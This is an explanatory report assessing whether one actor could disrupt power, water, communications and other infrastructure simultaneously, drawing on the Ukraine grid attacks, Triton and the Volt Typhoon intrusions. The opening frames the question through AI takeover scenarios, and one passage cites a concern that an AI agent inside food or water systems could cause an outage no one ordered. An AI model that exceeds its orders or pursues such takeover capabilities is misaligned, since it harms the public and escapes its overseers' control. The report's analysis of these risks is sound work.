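# How feasible is simultaneous compromise of heterogeneous critical infrastructure?

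## What would count as compromising many different infrastructure systems at once?

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as power, water, communications, transport and health care. The US government counts sixteen such sectors, from dams to financial services. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook on industrial computers from the US standards agency NIST, notes that people often describe these sectors as a "system of systems", because trouble in one can spread to others. All of these sectors now use computers to run physical equipment, so an intruder can in principle interfere with them from another continent.

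The claim under test is much stronger: that one actor could disable many different systems at once, such as the power grid, waterworks, phone networks and hospitals. Some accounts of AI takeover depend on it, since people without power or phones could hardly organise against the AI. Experienced people disagree about the claim even when the attacker is a state. Axios' *The Big One* asked seven former senior officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled attack would look like. Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, thought the tools would be powerful enough to "paralyze a country". Kevin Mandia, founder of the security firm Mandiant, expected a big attack to hit only one of utilities, communications, health care or logistics, because he saw no sense in using the best weapons on everything. His reason is about motive, so it leaves open whether anyone could disable them all at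 once.

Part of the disagreement is over what "compromised" means. The word can describe both a utility whose email a hacker can open with a stolen password and one whose pumps a hacker has stopped, though only the second attack has affected the water supply.

### Two kinds of computer in a small waterworks

Braham, Minnesota, has about 1,700 residents, a well, a treatment plant and a water tower. A cyberattack stopped the plant for a few hours in July 2026, according to McLaughlin's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). The town is a useful example because its small water system has counterparts to most of the important parts of a large utility.

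A town like this has office computers for email and billing, called information technology (IT), and computers that monitor and move physical things, called operational technology (OT). NIST describes the basic unit of OT as a control loop. A sensor measures something, such as the level in the water tower, and a controller compares the reading with a target and adjusts a motor or valve to correct the difference. In a small plant the controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that repeats this loop. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system oversees the PLCs. Its central computer gathers readings from scattered sites, shows them on a screen and lets an operator send new targets.

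Because the PLC controls its pump locally, an operator who loses the central screen can no longer monitor the pump, but it may well keep running. If the PLC is lost too, staff can often still work the pump by hand. NIST advises operators to plan for falling back from full automation to an emergency mode with more human involvement, and then to fully manual operation.

OT is also harder to repair than IT. Mike Searight, a former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, who now advises a security firm, told McLaughlin that utilities cannot update these devices on demand. The manufacturer has to certify the fix, the plant may have to shut down to install it, and sometimes no fix exists. This mattered less when OT was isolated and ran on specialised hardware and software. According to NIST, operators have since given up much of that isolation by adopting standard computers and network protocols,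 as well as remote access.

Operators can get some of it back in two main ways. Segmentation divides a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. In a town like Braham, that might mean a firewall between the billing office and the plant, with separate passwords on each side, so that a clerk who opens a malicious attachment does not expose the pumps. An air gap goes further and removes every network connection between the control system and the outside. Staff then carry data across by hand, such as on a USB drive, as TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* explains. Braham's mayor said that the town had taken its plant off the internet after the attack, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems*. That closes the direct route from outside, but the plant is air-gapped only if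 it also has no link to an office network that is online.

### Four levels of success

An intruder's progress falls into four levels, and most of the confusion in public discussion comes from reading one of them as another.

| Level | Meaning | In a town like Braham |
|---|---|---|
| Foothold | Unauthorised access to some part of an organisation's network, usually on the business side | The intruder can read the billing clerk's email |
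| Control access | The ability to change what physical equipment does | The intruder could switch off the well pump |
| Disruption | A loss of service or of automatic control that users or operators notice | The pump stops, or staff have to run it by hand |
| Lasting outage | A loss of service that operators cannot undo within days | The tower is empty and the plant is still down next week |

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state, is the clearest example of the gap between having a foothold in a network and having access to control systems. CISA's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, confirms intrusions into the IT networks of multiple organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. In some of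 them the group had kept its access for at least five years. There is much less evidence that it reached control systems. The advisory describes one confirmed case in which the intruders moved into a control system and could have entered a second, and it mentions other instances in which stolen credentials would have let them into control systems. The agencies still assess with high confidence that the purpose of the campaign is to disrupt these systems.

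*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) divides an attack on industrial equipment into two stages. The first is essentially spying. The second is much harder because engineers shape each control system around the process it runs, so the attacker has to build an attack for one particular site and test it on similar equipment. Someone who has broken into a town's network may still not know how long the well pump can stop before the water tower runs low. Knocking a control system out is significantly easier than making the equipment behave in a chosen way. Assante and Lee make one large exception for control equipment that operators have put directly on the internet, where an attacker can skip the first stage. McLaughlin likewise describes the 2026 water attacks as attacks on exposed devices with little or no protection.

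Control access need not lead to disruption either. The intruder may prefer to wait, as Volt Typhoon apparently has, or the machinery may not be in the state the intruder expects. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Seven Iranians*, prosecutors allege that Hamid Firoozi repeatedly entered the supervisory control system of the Bowman Dam in Rye, New York, over three weeks in 2013. They say he could read the water level and the status of the gate that controls the flow. His access would normally have let him move the gate too, but workers had manually disconnected it for maintenance. On a strict reading, Firoozi never had control access, though he did not know this.

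The levels do not always come in order, so an outage is weak evidence that an intruder had mastered the equipment. Assante and Lee warn that an intruder who is only exploring a control network can make equipment fail by accident. General Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, described a newer version of this concern to Axios, in which a state already inside food or water systems loses control of an AI agent, and the agent causes an outage the state never ordered.

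Disruption, as defined here, is a low bar, and an attack can meet it without residents noticing. For example, during the July 2026 attacks, Plymouth, Minnesota, had communication failures at two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations but continued operating manually, according to The Hacker News (2026). Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*, add that the city of about 80,000 saw no effect on water levels or quality.

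A lasting outage is a very high bar by comparison. The blackout across mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 does not meet it, because it was over within a day. Euronews (2026) reports that the blackout lasted up to 10 hours, and heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* says that some areas waited up to 16. The president of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, called it the most severe blackout in the European system in more than 20 years. ENTSO-E (2026) traced it not to an attack but to many interacting technical factors, including poor voltage control and generators that disconnected.

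### Three meanings of "at once"

"Simultaneous" can mean that an actor holds access to many systems at the same time, as Volt Typhoon has done across four sectors. This access can be lost when staff change passwords or replace machines. CISA describes the group returning to the same victims over several years to keep its stolen credentials current. When an actor launches an attack, it may therefore have working access to fewer systems than it originally compromised.

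It can also mean that an actor triggers effects at the same time. This requires access that works at every site on the chosen date and is sufficient to cause an effect. The Minnesota attacks come close to this. They hit more than 30 community water systems on 26 and 27 July 2026, although most of the publicly described effects were slight and brief.

The most important sense of "at once" for a society is that the effects overlap long enough to compound, which can happen because systems depend on one another. Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, give the example of an electrical substation that supplies both homes and the local water utility's pumping stations. If the substation fails, the pumps lose power even though nobody has tampered with them, which engineers call a cascading failure. In an escalating failure, one breakdown makes a separate one worse,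 as when a phone outage keeps a repair crew from ordering parts.

How far a power failure spreads to other systems depends on how long it lasts, and the Iberian blackout provides unusually good data on this. Batteries at Portuguese mobile phone sites last between two and eight hours, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, used phone signal data to track the loss of service as the batteries ran down. Before the power failed at 11:33, fewer than 0.1% of users in Portugal had no service. Within two hours the figure had passed 10%, and that evening it peaked at more than one in three. Home internet had also failed, which pushed extra traffic onto the mobile networks just as operators were trying to save power. DIGI, a newer operator with small battery reserves, had more than 90%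 of its subscribers without service within four hours, while the share at MEO, whose sites had large reserves, peaked at just over 16%.

Most of those phones would have kept working if the power had come back after an hour. So an attacker who wants several sectors down can either break into each of them, or break into the one that the rest depend on and keep it down until the batteries, fuel tanks and water towers are empty. The second route needs far fewer intrusions, but its success depends almost entirely on how long the outage lasts, and operators will be working to restore service the whole time.

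### Different in what way?

Heterogeneity means the differences between systems in equipment, software, layout, suppliers and operating practice. Systems differ even within a sector. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* reports that the United States has 152,000 public water systems, and Braham's cannot look much like New York City's. There are also differences between sectors, because a hospital, a railway and a power station do different things for different purposes.

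Suppose, as an invented example, that an attacker has access at ten sites, and at each site the access has an 80% chance of working on the chosen day. If the sites have nothing in common, the chance that all ten work is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If all ten share a weakness, such as the same flaw in the same product, the chance is closer to 80%, because the flaw is either still open everywhere or closed everywhere. Variety among the sites protects much less against an attacker who needs only most of them. With ten unrelated sites, the chance that at least seven work is about 88%.

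Sectors also overlap in the equipment they use. According to CBS News, officials warned that the 2026 attackers were exploiting one particularly vulnerable industrial computer, and McLaughlin's sources say that water, power and other industries rely on much the same ageing equipment. But the equipment runs different processes. The same model of PLC might dose chlorine in one building and move a conveyor belt in another. Shared equipment can therefore help an attacker gain control access in several sectors, and perhaps cause crude shutdowns. It helps much less with planned, lasting damage, which requires knowledge of each process.

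Takeover scenarios require one actor to disrupt several sectors during the same period, for long enough that the outages worsen one another. The strongest version of the claim also requires the outages to last. Gaining footholds in four sectors does not meet either standard, and neither does compromising thirty water systems in one state over two days.

### What the public record leaves out

The public record surely undercounts footholds, perhaps badly. Volt Typhoon was in some networks for at least five years before it was discovered, so other groups may be in other networks now. Assante and Lee write that industrial operators have historically had little visibility into their own networks and little forensic evidence after a break-in. The record may also omit some small disruptions that operators blamed on a faulty part. It is very unlikely to omit a lasting outage across several sectors,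 because outages that large are investigated closely. After the Iberian blackout, ENTSO-E's panel of 49 experts spent months working out what had gone wrong.

Victims and agencies also withhold information. Carlson (2026), in *Cyberattacks highlight risks to Minnesota drinking water systems*, found that only four of the estimated 30 affected systems had become public. The totals are also hard to interpret. Minnesota's IT agency counted a system as "impacted" if investigators had confirmed malicious activity, whether or not anyone lost water, as Stengle and Tucker reported. For the wider wave of attacks, the FBI confirmed incidents in at least seven states, while CBS News reported at least a dozen. Published totals like these can combine incidents from three of the four levels.

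Much of the expert comment comes from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security firm Dragos, told McLaughlin that he could not recall so many targets suffering operational effects at once, and that he knew of victims outside the water sector. Lee is probably well placed to know, but his second statement is thin evidence on a point as important as whether the attacks crossed sectors. The only other support for it in McLaughlin's account is an anonymous state official's concern about transport and energy.

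Attribution is often disputed or absent. US intelligence agencies judged that Iran was likely behind the Minnesota attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). Two weeks later, the government had still not officially named anyone. Minnesota's investigators saw similarities in timing and technology but had not established that the same culprit was behind every incident. This matters for claims about what one actor can do, because several groups attacking the same exposed devices in the same week could leave much the same public evidence.

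## How much work did it take to disrupt a single power grid?

The best evidence on how much work it takes to disrupt a power grid comes from Ukraine, where hackers tried to cause blackouts in 2015, in 2016 and twice in 2022. Investigators have published detailed accounts of each attempt, and the culprit is much less in doubt than in Minnesota. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) treats all four attempts as suspected operations of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. It attributes the most recent to Sandworm, a hacking group that US indictments have linked to a GRU unit.

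Nobody has published how many people worked on these attacks or what they cost, so the usual measure of effort is the time between break-in and blackout. This measure is rough because it leaves out any work the attackers did before they broke in, and it doesn't show how many teams were working or whether they finished early and waited for orders.

Ukraine was also an unusually convenient target for Russia. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) points to the two countries' similar languages, the Russian spies inside Ukrainian institutions and the Russian technology in many Ukrainian industrial plants. An attacker without these advantages would presumably need longer.

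### 2015: three companies in half an hour

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers struck three regional Ukrainian electricity distribution companies within 30 minutes of one another, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They used the companies' own control systems to switch off at least 27 substations, then disabled computers and communications equipment to slow the repair. Staff switched to manual operation and restored power within hours. The fullest account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), published by E-ISAC, through which North American power companies share warnings. Assante and Lee, who devised the two-stage model of industrial attacks described earlier, co-wrote it.

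E-ISAC believes the intruders had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months before the attack. It considers their greatest strength to be their patience in learning how each company worked, rather than their tools or technical expertise. Maschmeyer counts 19 months of preparation, starting from the first malicious emails in May 2014. By his account, the hackers took about five months to get from the office network to the control systems and another fourteen to learn how to operate them.

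The attackers had to study the three companies separately because each used a different distribution management system, the software that shows operators the state of their network and lets them switch substations on and off. But the attackers could reuse some of their work. They broke into all three companies in much the same way, and they aimed their destructive tools at things the companies had in common, such as Windows computers. Heterogeneity therefore made it more work to switch off the right substations, but did much less to protect the machines that staff needed for the recovery.

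Two things suggest the dates understate the effort. E-ISAC assesses with high confidence that the attackers tested their methods beforehand, probably on their own equipment, and this work left no trace in Ukraine. The emails that let them in were also part of a wider campaign that gained footholds in many Ukrainian organisations, only three of which had blackouts. It is unclear why the attackers chose those three.

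The attackers were also lucky. According to Maschmeyer, all the affected companies had discovered the intrusion months before the blackout, but none reported it or acted on it. A long dwell time can therefore reflect the victim's slow response as much as the intruder's good concealment.

Despite all this work, the effect on the country was small. According to Maschmeyer, the outage lasted up to six hours, affected less than 1% of the population and cut a day's electricity consumption by about 0.015%. E-ISAC rates the impact on the power system as low. The damage to the companies' control systems lasted longer, and two months later they were still running their networks under constraints.

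### 2016: one substation and a failed second step

Part of Kyiv lost power shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016. Power was back by 1:05 a.m., according to C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet. The attackers had built malware that operated the circuit breakers automatically, whereas people had operated them by hand in an attack a year earlier. *CRASHOVERRIDE*, a 2017 analysis by the industrial security firm Dragos, describes the malware as a framework that its makers could adapt to grids in other countries.

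The attackers hit only one substation, but it belonged to the high-voltage transmission network, which feeds the local distribution networks. CCDCOE's *Industroyer*, a case summary from NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, puts the loss at one-fifth of Kyiv's consumption at the time. An attacker who targets transmission instead of local distribution can evidently cut power to many more people through fewer sites.

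Estimates of the preparation time for the 2016 attack vary even more than those for 2015. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* dates the first access to early 2016, roughly ten months before the blackout. It also finds that the intruders began collecting the passwords that got them into the substation's control systems only on 1 December. C4ISRNET cites investigators who thought the attack had begun in the summer. One of them, Oleksii Yasynskyi, said that several groups had taken part, so the length of the preparation is a poor guide to the number of people involved.

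The blackout may have been only a first step, as Dragos concluded in a later reassessment. The malware also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect electrical equipment before a fault can damage it. SecurityWeek reports that Joe Slowik, the Dragos researcher behind the reassessment, believes the attackers hoped to cause wider outages and a destructive event. Damaged equipment could have prolonged the blackout, because operators can close a breaker in minutes but may need far longer to replace a wrecked transformer.

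That part of the attack failed. Maschmeyer, drawing on Slowik's work, attributes the failure to a basic mistake in how the malware addressed the equipment. The attackers' intention is inferred from the malware's design, and CCDCOE still describes their real purpose as unclear. But if Slowik is right, a state team with a year's experience of Ukraine's grid tried to cause physical damage and failed because it had misunderstood a detail of one site.

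### 2017: a safety system in Saudi Arabia

In the Triton attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant, intruders put malware on the plant's safety system, a separate set of controllers that shuts equipment down when conditions become dangerous. FireEye, a security firm that investigated the attack, later reported that the intruders had been in the plant's networks for almost a year before they reached the workstation engineers used to program those controllers.

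Disabling a plant's safety system could allow an explosion or a release of toxic gas, but the malware instead caused a fault that made the system shut the plant down. This happened twice in 2017, according to US prosecutors, who announced charges in 2022 against an employee of a Russian defence research institute. The shutdowns exposed the operation, and the intruders lost some of the most dangerous access on the public record because they could not predict how the equipment would respond.

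### 2022: much less preparation

By 2022 the attacks on Ukraine were taking far less time. Intruders were inside a regional energy company by 17 February, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, and scheduled a blackout for 8 April. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2023) reports that they had access for at least 51 days. The malware would have opened circuit breakers at eight high-voltage substations and could have left more than two million people without power. The company stopped the attack with help from Ukraine's computer emergency team and the security firm ESET. Idaho National Laboratory thinks the defenders probably realised what was happening just before the malware sent its commands.

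The figure of 51 days understates the work involved, because the attackers reused part of the 2016 malware, developed more than five years earlier. They still had to tailor it to this company's network and collect details of all eight substations. The reuse also invalidated one of the reasons Maschmeyer gave in 2021 for doubting that the 2016 attack was a rehearsal, namely that nobody had used its tools again.

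The next known attack succeeded in cutting power, on 10 October 2022. Proska and colleagues trace it to a break-in at a Ukrainian infrastructure organisation in or before June that year. The intruders probably opened breakers by sending commands through the victim's own outdated control software. The researchers estimate that the part of the attack aimed at the control system took as little as two months to develop. It may have been ready up to three weeks before the intruders used it, so they may have spent some of the four months between break-in and blackout waiting.

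Less is public about the damage. Proska and colleagues do not say how many customers were affected or how long the outage lasted. SC Magazine's *Ukraine's power grid targeted by Sandworm hackers last year*, a short item based on another outlet's reporting, says the outage lasted less than a day. The cyberattack coincided with missile strikes on infrastructure in the same city, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage it caused.

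Proska and colleagues think Sandworm could probably develop similar attacks quickly against control software from other manufacturers. If they are right, differences in software now hinder this attacker less than they did in 2015. They work for Mandiant, which sells protection against such attacks, but they also investigated this one themselves, and their reasoning is plausible. The intruders used functions already in the victim's software, which saved them much of the work of building special tools.

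### The subversive trilemma

Maschmeyer has a general explanation for why so much effort has produced so little. He argues that hacking is a form of subversion, like planting a spy in a ministry, because it secretly turns an adversary's own systems against it. Subversion takes fewer resources than war, but it depends on secrecy. An intruder who is discovered usually loses access, while a bomb still works if the enemy knows it is coming.

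From this he derives what he calls the subversive trilemma, a trade-off between three qualities of an operation:

- Speed is the time from the start of the operation to its effect.
- Intensity combines how severe the effect is at each target with how many targets it reaches.
- Control is the attacker's command over the target system and over the consequences of tampering with it.

An operation that gains speed, intensity or control tends to lose some of the other two. Attackers who hurry have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes and are easier to catch. Those who go after more systems, or more sensitive ones, give more defenders a chance to notice them. Keeping tight control takes careful study and usually means choosing fewer targets. Maschmeyer allows for rare exceptions in which hackers are both exceptionally skilled and exceptionally lucky. His example of an operation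 that put intensity and control first is Stuxnet, malware that took five years to develop and sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

Much of his evidence comes from the 2015 and 2016 blackouts. He argues that the second attack was more ambitious, took longer and achieved less. The first claim is sound if Slowik's reading is correct, but the other two depend on how one measures the time taken and the results.

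Maschmeyer gives 19 months of preparation for the 2015 attack and 31 for the 2016 attack. Both periods begin in May 2014, so the 31 months include all of the 19. The 2016 attack took only about 12 months if counted from the end of the 2015 attack, which makes it the faster of the two. It was the slower one if preparation is counted from first access to the victim's network, at about ten months compared with more than six for the 2015 attack.

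The comparison of effects is also weak. The 2016 outage was certainly shorter than the 2015 one, but it was probably larger. Maschmeyer reports a loss of 202.9 megawatts in 2016. Over an hour and a quarter, that is at most about 250 megawatt-hours, or very roughly 0.06% of Ukraine's average daily consumption, compared with the 0.015% he gives for 2015. The failed attack on the protective relays is much better evidence for his theory than the relative size of the two blackouts.

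The 2022 attacks are a fairer test of the trilemma because they came after its publication. The April attempt was quick and ambitious, and it failed because it was discovered, as the trilemma would predict. The October attack fits only partly. It was quick, and Proska and colleagues note that it involved fewer kinds of disruption than the 2015 and 2016 attacks, so intensity fell as speed rose. Control should have fallen too, yet the intruders apparently cut the power when they meant to. Triton fits well, since the intruders spent a year preparing for a very severe effect and then lost control.

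The theory is weak in that it can explain almost any outcome. A failed attack counts as a loss of control, and a successful one can count as low in intensity. A clear counterexample would be an attack that was fast, severe and well controlled, and none of these cases comes close. But the trilemma describes a trade-off at a given level of skill. It allows for attackers to become more skilled, and Sandworm seems to have become more efficient between 2015 and 2022.

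### Does the trilemma hold at scale?

The most detailed criticism comes from Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who has worked on cyber policy in the White House. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022), he accepts that the trade-offs between speed, intensity and control are real but doubts that they are peculiar to subversion, since a Second World War bomber commander also had to balance them. He would add secrecy as a fourth quality, because some attackers take great care to stay hidden and others hardly bother. In *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022), Maschmeyer replies that secrecy causes the trade-offs, because an attacker must stay hidden enough to keep access until the attack, and the effort of staying hidden limits the other three.

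This dispute is mostly about definitions, but Healey's objection about scale has more bearing on simultaneous attacks. He argues that studies of single attacks on single victims miss the most important kind, in which one operation reaches many victims. His main example is the Russian intrusion into the software company SolarWinds, which gave the intruders access to 18,000 organisations. That was espionage, so NotPetya, which he mentions only in passing, is a closer comparison with the blackouts. Sandworm released this self-spreading program in 2017. It took only about six months to prepare and disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine. It was the only one of the five operations in Maschmeyer's study that had a measurable strategic effect, reducing Ukraine's economic output for the year by about 0.5%.

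Maschmeyer argues that the larger an attack is, the more likely the attackers are to lose control of it. NotPetya spread to 65 countries, including Russia, and led to sanctions on the GRU's leaders. He asks what goal such an attack could serve apart from creating mayhem. His argument applies well to a government with an economy and allies to protect, but poorly to an attacker who wants mayhem. By control, he means both making the attack work and keeping it from spreading too far. An attacker who is indifferent to collateral damage doesn't need to limit the spread, but would still need to make the attack work.

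NotPetya could spread so widely because it only had to destroy data on ordinary computers, which are much alike everywhere. The grid attacks were harder because they depended on knowledge of specific equipment. In both 2015 and April 2022 the attackers needed information about particular substations, and in 2016 a misunderstanding of the equipment was enough to spoil the most dangerous part of the plan. NotPetya's scale is therefore poor evidence that anyone could black out hundreds of power companies with the same six months of work.

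Healey also objects that judging operations one at a time can miss their cumulative effect. In Ukraine, the attackers carried tools and experience from one attack to the next, but the defenders learned too. Maschmeyer credits the quick recovery in 2016 partly to what the grid operator had learned from the 2015 attack. Healey expects new technology, including AI, to help attackers more than defenders, because few organisations can afford the best defences. Maschmeyer accepts that technology may change the trade-offs but doubts that it will remove them. Both were writing in 2022, before AI agents could do much of this work.

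The two largely agree about the record up to that point. Healey observed in 2013 that the effects of cyberattacks had been either widespread or lasting, but never both. The power cuts in Ukraine were all brief. In the table below, preparation time is counted from the first known access unless otherwise noted, and a dash marks a figure with no reliable public source.

| Attack | Preparation | Sites | Effect | Recovery |
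|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | More than 6 months (E-ISAC); 19 months from the first emails (Maschmeyer) | 3 companies, at least 27 substations | About 225,000 customers lost power | Power within about 6 hours; networks still constrained after 2 months |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | About 10 months (Idaho National Laboratory) | 1 transmission substation | About one-fifth of the city's consumption lost; attempt on protective relays failed | Just over an hour |
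| Saudi Arabia, 2017 (Triton) | Almost a year to reach the safety system | 1 petrochemical plant | 2 emergency shutdowns | — |
| Ukraine, April 2022 | At least 51 days, with some code from 2016 | 1 company, 8 substations targeted | No outage; more than 2 million people at risk | None needed for power |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | About 4 months, of which perhaps 2 on the control-system attack | 1 organisation; number of substations — | Unplanned outage; number of customers — | Less than a day (SC Magazine) |

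## How many networks can one actor hold unseen, and for how long?

The attackers in Ukraine never cut the power at more than three companies at a time. Attackers who wanted to hit a hundred organisations on the same day would have to break into each one and keep their access unnoticed until they were ready to attack all of them. The best public evidence on whether this is possible comes from the intrusions of the Chinese group Volt Typhoon.

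### Volt Typhoon's reach

Microsoft and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) exposed the group on 24 May 2023. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates its break-ins on the US mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with US military bases, from mid-2021. Some were probably older, because CISA reported in February 2024 that the group had been in some networks for at least five years. That puts it there by early 2019, about four years before the first public warning.

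Besides communications, energy, transport and water, Bamber and Shelley list manufacturing, construction, shipping, government, information technology and education. CISA says some victims were small organisations with limited security that provided critical services to larger organisations or important places.

Nobody has published a full count of the organisations Volt Typhoon has compromised. US officials told reporters that any number "is likely an underestimate", according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*. One partial figure comes from Nick Lawler, who manages a small utility in Massachusetts. The American Public Power Association reports that the FBI called him in November 2023 to say his utility was one of about 200 critical infrastructure organisations the group had hacked. In Boston 25 News' *Targeting American Utilities*, Lawler speaks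 of 200 utilities, a more alarming claim. Both versions seem to rest on his memory of what federal agents told him.

Black Lotus Labs, the security research team of the telecommunications company Lumen, has notified hundreds of victims of a newer Volt Typhoon operation, according to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026). The victims include water, energy, rail, aviation and emergency services, but also universities and IT firms.

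These are running totals. The number of networks the group could have used on any one day is almost certainly lower, because some victims have removed the intruders and some stolen passwords no longer work.

### Why the agencies suspect preparation for sabotage

Spying and preparing for sabotage look much the same at first, since both start with a quiet break-in. A spy then normally keeps stealing documents, whereas Volt Typhoon did very little in most networks once it had working passwords, except explore and renew its access.

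The files it did take were mostly useful for causing physical effects. In one case, CISA says, they included diagrams and documents about SCADA systems, protective relays and switchgear, which connects and disconnects parts of an electrical network. The choice of victims is also evidence against ordinary espionage, because a small town's water department has few secrets that would justify five years of effort by a foreign government.

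In May 2023, Microsoft had only medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis. By February 2024, after working inside victims' networks, the US agencies had high confidence that it had a broader plan covering several sectors.

China denies any involvement. The agencies are probably right about what the access is for, although their interpretation can't show whether China would ever decide to use it. A military planner might want the same diagrams to choose missile targets, which would explain some of the evidence, but not why the group kept renewing its access while stealing so little.

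### Ten months in Littleton

Lawler's utility, the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, has the most complete public timeline of any victim. It supplies electricity to two towns north-west of Boston and water to one of them. It owns no power stations and isn't part of the high-voltage system that serves the wider region.

The intruders got in by February 2023, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months*. The public warning about Volt Typhoon came out in May, but the intruders were still there in November, when the FBI called Lawler on a Friday. He thought the call was a scam, partly because the agent wanted him to click a link sent to his personal email. He believed it only after federal agents came to his office the following Monday and he saw the records of the intruders' activity.

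Those records came from sensors that Littleton had started installing on its control network a month or two before the call. The sensors helped show where the intruders had been, but nobody at the utility was yet in a position to benefit from them when the FBI alerted it. Dragos, which supplied the equipment, says the discovery led it to skip the planned schedule and put the system into use quickly.

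Federal officials watched the intruders for about another month to study their methods, and the network remained exposed during that time. Littleton then rebuilt the network from scratch with CISA's help and separated its most important parts. Lawler said a utility of Littleton's size didn't have the staff to do this alone.

Boston 25 News reports that the attack didn't affect the utility's operations. The intruders took information about operating procedures and the grid's layout, and Dragos found traces of them close to the control equipment. Office and control traffic shared one network, and an administrator's password gave access to all of it. So the intruders may well have been able to reach the controls, but there is no public report that they did.

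### How close the group came to the machinery

Most of the evidence, including that from Littleton, concerns footholds, and none of it shows that Volt Typhoon has caused a disruption.

CISA gives the most detail about an unnamed water utility. Over nine months, the intruders worked their way to a server next to the control systems. The server held saved connections to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation, and CISA says the group "potentially had access" to them. The victim could be Littleton, which also runs both water and electricity, so the two cannot safely be counted as separate cases.

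CISA confirmed one entry into a control system, but even that doesn't quite prove the intruders had access to the controls, because the advisory doesn't describe what they could have done there.

The group seems to have moved closer since then. Dragos' *Launched* (2026), a summary of the firm's annual report, describes intrusions into engineering workstations, the computers engineers use to program controllers. The intruders copied settings and alarm data and tried to learn what would stop a process. Dragos considers this part of the second stage in Assante and Lee's model, in which an attacker prepares for one particular site. The summary doesn't give the number of sites. At each one, the group would presumably still need much of the preparation that took months in Ukraine.

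| Case | Highest level shown | Time inside |
|---|---|---|
| Most networks in CISA's advisory | Foothold | At least 5 years in some |
| Unnamed water utility (CISA) | Foothold; control access possible | 9 months |
| Unnamed organisation (CISA) | Entry to one control system; control access likely | — |
| Littleton (The Record) | Foothold; control access possible | About 10 months |
| Sites in 2025, number unknown (Dragos) | Entry to engineering workstations; control access likely | — |

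### Attempts to remove it

In early 2024 the FBI and the Justice Department disrupted a network of hijacked routers that Volt Typhoon had used to disguise its traffic. According to the FBI, the network was only part of the group's operation (Fortune, 2024). Taking down such a network cuts off one route to the victims but leaves the intruders' footholds in place, so they can get back in if they find another route and the passwords they hold still work.

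Volt Typhoon already had another route, a constantly changing set of hijacked devices that Black Lotus Labs calls Silent Train. The group had been running it since late 2023 and relied on it more heavily after the takedown. According to Kapko, the group could assemble a new chain of devices in less than two minutes. Michael Horka, who led the research, said this made Silent Train hard to disrupt because "there isn't one network to take down". Black Lotus Labs published its findings in October 2026, about three years after the operation began. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who say the operation also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

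Officials and industry disagree about how much of the original access is left. Kristina Walter, a senior National Security Agency official, told a conference in July 2025 that the campaign had failed to keep its access, according to HSToday's *Volt Typhoon Was ‘Not Successful’ at Persisting in Critical Infrastructure, NSA Says*. Rob Lee of Dragos said in February 2026 that the group was still breaking into American infrastructure. He thought that several of the largest electricity companies could find and remove it, but that many water utilities would never be able to. He also said that "we will never find" some of the compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries.

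Both have an interest in their answer, since Walter's agency was partly responsible for removing the group and Lee's company sells the means of finding it. Later evidence favours Lee's view that the group is still active. *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that in April 2026 CISA and agencies from several other countries warned that Volt Typhoon and similar groups were working through hijacked home and office devices. The Silent Train findings followed six months later. Walter could still be right that the agencies cleared out most of the footholds they knew about in 2023, but no published figures show whether they did.

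### Salt Typhoon and the phone companies

A second Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, gained broad reach by breaking into telecommunications companies across the United States, each of which carries the calls and data of a great many other organisations. Investigators discovered the intrusions in 2024, and that December the White House put the number of companies at nine, far fewer organisations than Volt Typhoon entered.

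The group had probably been active for years by then. Silent Push's *Salt Typhoon and UNC4841* lists 45 internet domains linked to Salt Typhoon or to a Chinese group with similar habits, the oldest registered in May 2020. Registering a domain shows preparation but doesn't prove a break-in, so the date is only weak evidence of how long the group held its access. Exposure did not end the campaign. In CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026), Michael Machtinger, a senior FBI cyber official, describes the threat as "still very much ongoing".

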